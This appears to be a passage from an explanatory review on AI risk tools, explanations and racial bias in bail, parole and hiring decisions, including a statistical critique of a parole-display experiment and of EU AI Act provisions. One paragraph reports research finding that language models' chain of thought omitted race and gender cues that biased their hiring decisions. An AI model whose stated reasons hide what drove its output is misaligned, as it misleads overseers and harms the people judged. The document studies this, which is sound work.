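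The researchers then used a model that relied on race and gender but not on earlier jail terms or missed court dates. One of its rules classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, also written as rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender appear | Jail terms and missed court dates appear | Would deploy the model |
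|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations described the same model, and each matched its classifications in at least 97% of new cases. An explanation can match a model this closely without mentioning race because it can use proxies for race. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most students whose explanation didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model, and the students' written reasons confirm that their answers depended largely on whether the explanation mentioned these two features.

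Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between roughly one in ten and seven or more in ten is too large to dismiss. Because the students judged whether to deploy a model rather than whether to detain anyone, the result applies more to approving a tool than to using it day to day.

Their mistake was to treat a clean explanation as strong evidence of a fair model. How strong it is depends on how often biased models also produce clean explanations. Let *q* be the probability that a model is biased before anyone sees an explanation, and *s* the share of biased models whose explanations show no protected attribute. If fair models always produce clean explanations, then

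probability of bias after a clean explanation = *qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose half of all models are biased, so *q* is 0.5. If only 20% of biased models produce clean explanations, seeing one lowers the probability that the model is biased from 50% to 17%. If 80% do, the probability falls only to 44%. If a vendor always chooses an explanation that leaves out race, *s* is 1 and the probability remains 50%. A reader who sees only the explanation cannot estimate *s*.

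This omission can be unintentional. In Schoeffer and colleagues' occupation experiment, participants who saw job-related words highlighted accepted many stereotyped errors, even though the highlighted words were the ones that model used. Language models raise a related problem. They can write out reasons before they answer, in text called a chain of thought, and a reader might expect prejudice to show up there.

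In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested language models on hiring decisions. They found that the models inferred candidates' demographic characteristics from subtle cues such as college affiliations, and that this biased their decisions, but the bias was invisible in the chain of thought. Like the reasons given by Norton and colleagues' participants, the models' written reasons left out something that had influenced the choice. This omission doesn't mean that the models were trying to hide a motive.

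Simple anti-bias prompts failed when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to the hiring task, although earlier research had suggested that such prompts could eliminate demographic bias in controlled tests. The researchers did reduce the bias by identifying patterns in the model's internal activity that correlated with race and gender, and neutralising them while the model ran. Bias usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%, with little loss of performance.

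This evidence is about hiring, not bail or parole, but it suggests that if courts use language models to write risk assessments, the absence of race from the written reasons won't prove that race had no influence. A better check is to change only the cues to a defendant's race and see whether the assessment changes.

### When reasons help people expose a bias

Defenders of explanations reply that hiding the reasons would be worse. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who don't know why a system decided against them cannot challenge an unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decision. In *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) similarly writes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

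The reply is most convincing for factual errors. A defendant who learns that a missed court date raised his score can show that the missed date belongs to another man with the same name. To do this he needs only the explanation of his score and his own records, whether or not the model is biased.

Discrimination is harder for one person to prove. A Black defendant who reads that his prior arrests raised his score cannot tell whether the tool treated a white defendant with the same arrests more leniently. To find out, he needs to see the decisions in comparable cases or rerun the tool with a different race in his profile.

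Lakkaraju and Bastani found some evidence that such access helps. They let the six remaining law students explore the biased bail model through an interactive tool. The students could ask, for example, how the model made predictions for defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the share among students who had read its actual rules. Six people are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result suggests a possible benefit to weigh against the warning from 2021.

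The setting probably matters, because the law students could reject the model outright, while a person deciding a single case must decide what to do with a prediction that may be right for reasons unrelated to the bias. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment and Ibrahim and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, explanations helped people recognise an unfair model but did not lead them to correct for the unfairness.

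Reasons are therefore most likely to expose bias when they reflect what actually changed the output, and when the reader can compare cases and has the authority to correct or withdraw the tool. An auditor or an appeal court may meet these conditions. A judge with a static list and twenty hearings that morning usually doesn't, and a defendant with a one-page letter is even further from meeting them.

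### How courts and the EU AI Act treat reasons

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a COMPAS score should not determine "the severity of a sentence or whether an offender is incarcerated", and that judges must learn about the limitations of risk assessment tools (quoted in Lai and Tan).

The limit on how judges use the score is hard to enforce by reading their reasons. A judge swayed by a high score can cite the same facts that a judge who obeyed the limit would cite, such as the offence and the criminal record, perhaps without realising that the score made those facts seem more serious. The research on casuistry gives little reason to expect their written judgments to differ. It would be more informative to compare the sentences given by judges who saw the score with those given by judges who did not.

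Telling judges about a tool's limitations may help, but the wording matters. Lai and Tan falsely told some crowdworkers that their model was right about 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. This should have made people ignore the model, but they followed it more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times", people followed it about 10% less often, and no longer significantly more than those who were told nothing. A warning that gives only a percentage could thus increase the trust it is meant to limit. Judges may understand percentages better than crowdworkers do, but it would be easy to test the wording on them first.

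The European Union has gone further and given people a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in law enforcement and the administration of justice. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Partly for this reason, it is likely to have limited practical effect alongside the similar right in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, according to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

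Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but recent amendments make its practical reach uncertain. In July 2026, the EU adopted a package known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed many of the act's rules. The main obligations on high-risk systems in areas such as employment, policing and justice now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending text, from the Council of the EU (2026), postpones only the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and its wording is unchanged in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

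But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so until December 2027 an authority could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that the right therefore doesn't apply. Under the amended Article 111, the act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a prison service already uses a risk tool, it might therefore be several years before a prisoner could rely on Article 86.

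Even where Article 86 clearly applies, it gives a right to an explanation of only one decision. A parole board could truthfully tell a prisoner that an AI system rated him as high-risk, that the board gave the rating some weight, and that his record and lack of housing were the main elements of its decision. This could satisfy Article 86 even if the system rates prisoners from his ethnic group more harshly than others with the same record. The prisoner would know which claims about himself to dispute, but would have no evidence of how the system treats his group.

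Other parts of the amended act are better suited to finding that evidence. Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation about an AI system through market surveillance authorities when they need it for their work. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, nobody can calculate whether a tool's false positive rate differs between ethnic groups, even if every prisoner receives a letter that carefully explains the decision.

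## Parole decisions made with a display of the model's ethnic bias

An equality body can compare a risk tool's error rates across ethnic groups, but the official deciding a prisoner's case usually sees only the tool's advice about that prisoner. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix, Ahmad and Roach showed the group comparison to the person deciding as well. Their display put a measure of the model's supposed ethnic bias beside every parole recommendation, but gave no reasons for the recommendation. Goyal and colleagues had instead told participants in a loan study once that the model was biased.

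The measured racial gaps were smaller when participants saw the display, but participants made four times as many decisions with it as they did alone. That difference in the number of decisions would shrink the gaps by about as much even if the display had no effect, so the smaller gaps are not good evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the display made decisions fairer.

### Balanced candidates and simulated advice

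The 48 participants were non-experts recruited online, all born and living in the United States: 12 Black women, 12 Black men, 12 white women and 12 white men. They read profiles showing each parole candidate's photograph, name, age, sex, ethnicity, current charge and counts of earlier offences. For each one, they decided whether to grant parole, predicted whether the candidate would commit another crime within two years, and rated their confidence. The fairness results are about the parole decisions.

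The profiles came from the COMPAS data, but the researchers altered them so that race and sex carried no information about reoffending. They drew equal numbers of reoffenders and non-reoffenders from each combination of race and sex, then copied each criminal record, with its outcome, to the other three combinations. For example, one real defendant was a 39-year-old white woman charged with battery who had no earlier offences and did not reoffend. The researchers also used her record and outcome for a 24-year-old white man, a 54-year-old Black woman and a 31-year-old Black man.

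In the balanced set, prior crimes are no longer a proxy for race, so relying on them produces no racial gap on average. The disadvantage is that most of the candidates are not real people, so a decision about the 24-year-old man counts as "correct" if it matches what happened to a 39-year-old woman with the same record.

Every participant worked under three conditions, in an order that varied between people. They judged 8 candidates from the profile alone, 16 with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with a recommendation and the bias display.

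The researchers assigned the recommendations themselves instead of using a real model. They paired every combination of race, sex and outcome with one recommendation to grant parole and one to deny it, so the "AI" was right about exactly half the candidates in each group. In the condition with the display, each of these pairings appeared twice, once with a low bias shown and once with a high one. The number of decisions therefore doubled each time the researchers added something to the screen.

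### What the bias display showed

A red dashed line on a chart marked the size and direction of the model's overall bias. Horizontal bars showed how much each feature contributed to the bias, and a pop-up note described the effect on the people concerned. Participants watched a short video about the chart before using it.

The chart defined bias through precision, also called positive predictive value. This is the share of people recommended for denial who do go on to reoffend:

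bias = precision for the majority group − precision for the minority group.

If 70% of white candidates and 50% of Black candidates recommended for denial would have reoffended, the bias is 20 percentage points. The researchers initially set the threshold between low and high bias at 20% and adjusted it after pilot tests.

Daish and colleagues also describe how to calculate the bars for a real model. You shuffle the values of one feature, such as prior crimes, among the defendants, recalculate the bias, and average the result over many shuffles. The feature's contribution is the original bias minus this average. If the bias falls from 20 points to 8, prior crimes contributed 12 points. In the experiment, however, the figures came from a random number generator, so the display did not help participants work out which recommendations were wrong.

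The choice of measure would matter a great deal in a real court. By ProPublica's figures, COMPAS would have a bias of −4 points on this chart (59% − 63%), which is low and slightly against white defendants. Yet its false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants, so the display could reassure a judge about a tool that ProPublica criticised.

Participants correctly identified the amount of bias from the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, which the researchers call a high degree of understanding. If the question about amount had only two answers, low and high, guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Participants found the system harder to use with the display, rating its usability at 65.2 out of 100, compared with 72.8 for recommendations alone.

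### Racial gaps and the number of decisions

The researchers measured each participant's racial gap as the absolute difference between the participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates. Averaged over all 48 participants, this gap fell from 26.6 points with the profile alone to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the display. A test of the three conditions together gave a p-value of 0.0002.

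An absolute gap in accuracy between two groups can't be negative, so chance differences in either direction increase it. Suppose an unbiased person judges four candidates from each group and has a 60% chance of judging any candidate correctly. This person gets the same number right in both groups only 28% of the time. In the other 72% of cases, the gap is at least 25 points, because each candidate is a quarter of the group.

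More decisions reduce this noise. With *n* candidates in each group and a probability *p* of being right about each one, the average gap due to chance is roughly

2√(*p*(1 − *p*) / (π*n*)),

so four times as many candidates halve it. The next table compares the reported gaps with exact chance gaps. The chance figures are this reference's own calculation from the binomial distribution and do not appear in the paper.

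| | Profile alone | Recommendation | Recommendation and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Candidates in each racial group | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Chance gap for someone right 60% of the time | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Racial gap in denials of parole | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
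| Chance gap for someone who denies parole half the time | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

The three reported racial gaps in accuracy are no larger than an unbiased group would produce, and all are within two standard errors of the chance figures. The gaps in denials, which measure unequal decisions more directly, are also close to the chance figures. The researchers do not report how often participants denied parole, but any rate between 40% and 60% gives nearly the same chance gaps.

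In the two conditions with recommendations, the accuracy gaps are slightly smaller than expected by chance, perhaps because of the balanced design. Someone who followed every recommendation would judge exactly half of each group correctly and have no gap, so relying on the recommendations even a little makes the gaps smaller than independent guesses would.

The gap in accuracy between male and female candidates also fell, from 24.5 points to 17.2 and then 11.0, although the display gave no information about sex. The researchers see this as a wider improvement in fairness. The growing number of decisions is a simpler explanation, since it affects both gaps equally. It also explains why the standard deviation of participants' overall accuracy scores, which do not involve race or sex, fell from 15.8 points to 11.6 and then 9.6. Chance alone would give 17.3, 12.2 and 8.7.

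The measured gap would shrink even if the bias were real and constant. If someone were right about 65% of white candidates and 55% of Black candidates in all three conditions, their measured gap would average about 28 points in the first, 21 in the second and 16 in the third.

### Correcting the gaps for chance

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved that several common measures of disparity are too high on average, and found the same in simulations for the others they examined. One of these measures is the difference between the highest and lowest group, which is the absolute gap when there are two groups. The error is largest when groups are small.

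Lum and colleagues correct for it by working with squared differences. For two groups, their result amounts to

average squared gap = true squared gap + *σ*₁² + *σ*₂²,

where *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the sampling variances of the two groups' rates. Subtracting the variances leaves an estimate of the true squared gap.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough version of this correction. For decisions from the profile alone, the average squared gap in accuracy was 0.266² + 0.221², or about 0.12. The expected noise, which is the sum of the two sampling variances, was also 0.12 (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 4), so the corrected estimate is about zero. With recommendations, the average squared gap was 0.04 and the expected noise was 0.06. With the display, they were 0.02 and 0.03. Subtracting the noise gives a negative number in both cases, and a squared gap cannot be negative, so Lum and colleagues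 would set both estimates to zero.

Participants may still have been biased. With 48 people judging four candidates per group, the estimate of bias when they saw only the profile is so uncertain that individual biases of around 20 points could have gone unnoticed. The experiment cannot show that the display reduced a bias if it cannot detect one before people see the display.

Daish and colleagues did consider the unequal numbers of decisions. They ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment and say that the variability introduced by the design was not significant. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives details, so we don't know which measure they simulated. If it was plain accuracy or a signed gap, the averages would be the same in every condition and the simulation would show no problem. If it was the absolute gap, 48 simulated people without any bias should produce a significant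 difference between 8 and 32 decisions more than 90% of the time.

In the abstract, the researchers write that the display "marginally improved fairness" compared with recommendations alone, but in the conclusion they call decisions made with the display significantly fairer. They report no separate test of the racial gaps in these two conditions.

### Precision when someone denies nobody parole

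The researchers conclude that the display also helped people deny parole more accurately. Average precision, the share of denied candidates who would have reoffended, rose from 45.3% with the profile alone to 53.5% with recommendations and 62.8% with the display.

The figure of 45.3% is suspiciously low. Half the candidates were reoffenders, so someone who denied parole at random would have a precision of 50% on average. If participants as a group were right 60% of the time and denied parole to a share *d* of the candidates, their combined precision would have to be

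0.5 + 0.05 / *d*,

which is 60% when they deny half the candidates and never less than 55%.

The most likely explanation is how the researchers scored participants who denied nobody parole. Precision for these participants is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The degrees of freedom in the published test show that all 48 participants were included in every condition, but the researchers don't say how they handled these cases. Scoring them as zero would lower the average. For example, if a fifth of the participants had denied nobody and the rest had an average precision of 57%, the reported average would be about 46%.

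A participant is much more likely to deny parole to nobody over 8 decisions than over 32, so this scoring would create an improvement from one condition to the next. With the display, the reported 62.8% is close to what the formula gives for people who are right 60% of the time and deny parole to four in ten candidates. Averaging over individuals may also have contributed, because someone who denied one candidate counts as much as someone who denied six.

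The same problem affects the racial gap in precision. A participant who denied parole to one white reoffender and no Black candidates would have a precision of 100% for white candidates and, under this rule, 0% for Black candidates. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant change in this gap.

### A design that could settle the question

A new experiment should give each participant the same number of candidates in every condition and report signed gaps, such as the denial rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates. Without bias, a signed gap averages zero however many decisions people make. It also shows which group a bias harms, while an absolute gap is the same whether a participant is harsher on Black candidates or on white candidates.

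Daish and colleagues chose absolute gaps after pilot tests because opposite biases can cancel out in an average. Reporting two results would address this reasonable concern. The average signed gap would show whether the group as a whole favoured one race, and the corrected squared gap would show how strongly individuals were biased in either direction. With 16 candidates per racial group in each condition, a study with 48 people could reliably detect a change of about ten points in the average signed gap. Detecting a smaller change would require more participants.

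The existing data could answer part of the question. The researchers could repeatedly draw balanced sets of eight decisions from the longer conditions and recalculate the gaps. If the gaps were still smaller with the display than with the profile alone, the number of decisions could not be the reason.

The researchers could also compare decisions within the condition that used the display, where each participant made 16 decisions with a chart showing low bias and 16 with one showing high bias. If people were correcting for the model's bias, they should more often overrule recommendations to deny Black candidates parole when the chart shows strong bias against Black candidates. The researchers do not report this comparison, although it tests their explanation most directly.

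The researchers argue that varying the order of the conditions makes it less likely that mere awareness of bias caused the change. But everyone who saw the chart was also reminded of bias, whatever the order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the information in the chart. Adding a group that sees only a written warning that the model may be biased would help separate them.

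### Showing people a model of their own bias

Explanations raise concerns about the decider's prejudice as well as the model's. People are poor judges of how a biased system affects them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a biased algorithm increased participants' bias as much as an accurate one increased their accuracy, yet participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

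People also have trouble seeing their own bias. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) describes nine experiments in which people rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. Each profile included useful details, such as a star rating, and something that could bias the rating, such as the driver's photograph or a host's name that suggested the host was Black or white. Participants then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how much the biasing detail had influenced the ratings they saw.

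Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the researchers showed them their own ratings and falsely said that an algorithm had produced them. This also happened when participants could earn money for accurate judgements, and when they belonged to the disadvantaged group. They saw no such difference in how much star ratings influenced the results, so they were not simply assuming that algorithms respond more strongly to everything.

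Morewedge explains the difference in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. People check their own decisions for bias by trying to remember whether they thought about race, and usually they did not. When they check the decisions of another person or an algorithm, they have to look at the results, where a pattern is harder to excuse. A judge who sincerely remembers detaining a man for missing a court date is relying on memory in the same way, and might notice more in a summary of the last hundred orders.

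In the final experiment, participants could correct their own ratings, which were labelled either as theirs or as those of an algorithm trained on their decisions. They corrected the ratings more often when they were labelled as an algorithm's, and the corrected ratings were less biased. Only the label differed, so a difference in the number of decisions cannot explain the result.

However, participants were revising old ratings after the researchers had told them which bias to look for, so the experiment does not show that their next ratings would be fairer. The label may also let people blame the algorithm for their own bias. In Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, Morewedge acknowledges that the research is early but sees a use for it in training.

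### Teaching people to decide more evenly

Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) measured later decisions in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*. They asked 459 crowdworkers in Japan to judge 100 profiles each. Some played a landlord looking for tenants with high incomes, and others played a credit examiner looking for risky borrowers. The landlords were told to choose equal shares of white and non-white tenants, and the credit examiners equal shares of men and women. The researchers kept only people who favoured white tenants or male borrowers by at least 3 percentage points, of whom 99 completed the experiment.

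Fifty of them received only their own figures, for example that they had rated 25.4% of white applicants but 12.2% of the others as high earners. The other 49 also received lessons based on a model. The software fitted a logistic regression to each person's decisions to estimate how they weighed education, occupation and other features. It then trained a second version that stayed as close to those decisions as possible while rating the groups more evenly. Participants saw the two sets of weights side by side, along with profiles they should have judged differently. After five rounds of feedback and practice, they judged another 100 profiles without help.

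Unfairness fell for many people in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The experiment used equal numbers of decisions before and after and recorded the direction of each gap, so it avoids the two main problems with the parole study. But it selected people for a high first score, which creates another problem. Someone with no racial preference who picked 20% of the profiles at random would pass the 3-point threshold about one time in three. People who passed this way would have an average gap of about 9 points, which would fall to around zero on the next test without any teaching, because of regression to the mean. Yang and colleagues had no group without feedback, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement this effect explains.

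The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, because both went through the same selection. The lessons changed what people reported paying attention to. Before and after, participants named up to five features that had mattered to them, and the researchers measured the change as

1 − (features named both times / features named at least once).

Someone who names age, education and occupation before, and age, education and working hours afterwards, scores 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. People who had the lessons scored significantly higher than those who saw only two percentages. They were also less confident that their decisions were fair, but their decisions were not measurably fairer.

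Participants responded differently to the two kinds of feedback. Of the 50 who saw only their own figures, 14 objected to evening out the groups' selection rates, and most of those who tried to improve just adjusted how many people they picked from each group. Of the 49 who had lessons, 19 noticed a bias in their own criteria, such as relying heavily on education, and 11 rejected the advice. Many disliked the emphasis on race and gender.

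The lessons also drew some people's attention to protected attributes. One participant wrote, "I also included race, age, and family structure in the criteria." This person named race because a system designed to make decisions fairer had suggested it. In a survey like the one Liu and colleagues used, the answer would be easy to misread as prejudice. Most participants tried to improve by favouring the disadvantaged group, but some overcorrected.

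Yang and colleagues advise against such teaching where people disagree about the standard of fairness, as in legal interpretation. Parole is similar. The system taught people to select the same share of each group, but a parole board might think it fairer to equalise false positive rates, or to treat prisoners with the same record alike. When rearrest rates differ between groups, a board that learns to meet one of these standards will often move further from another.
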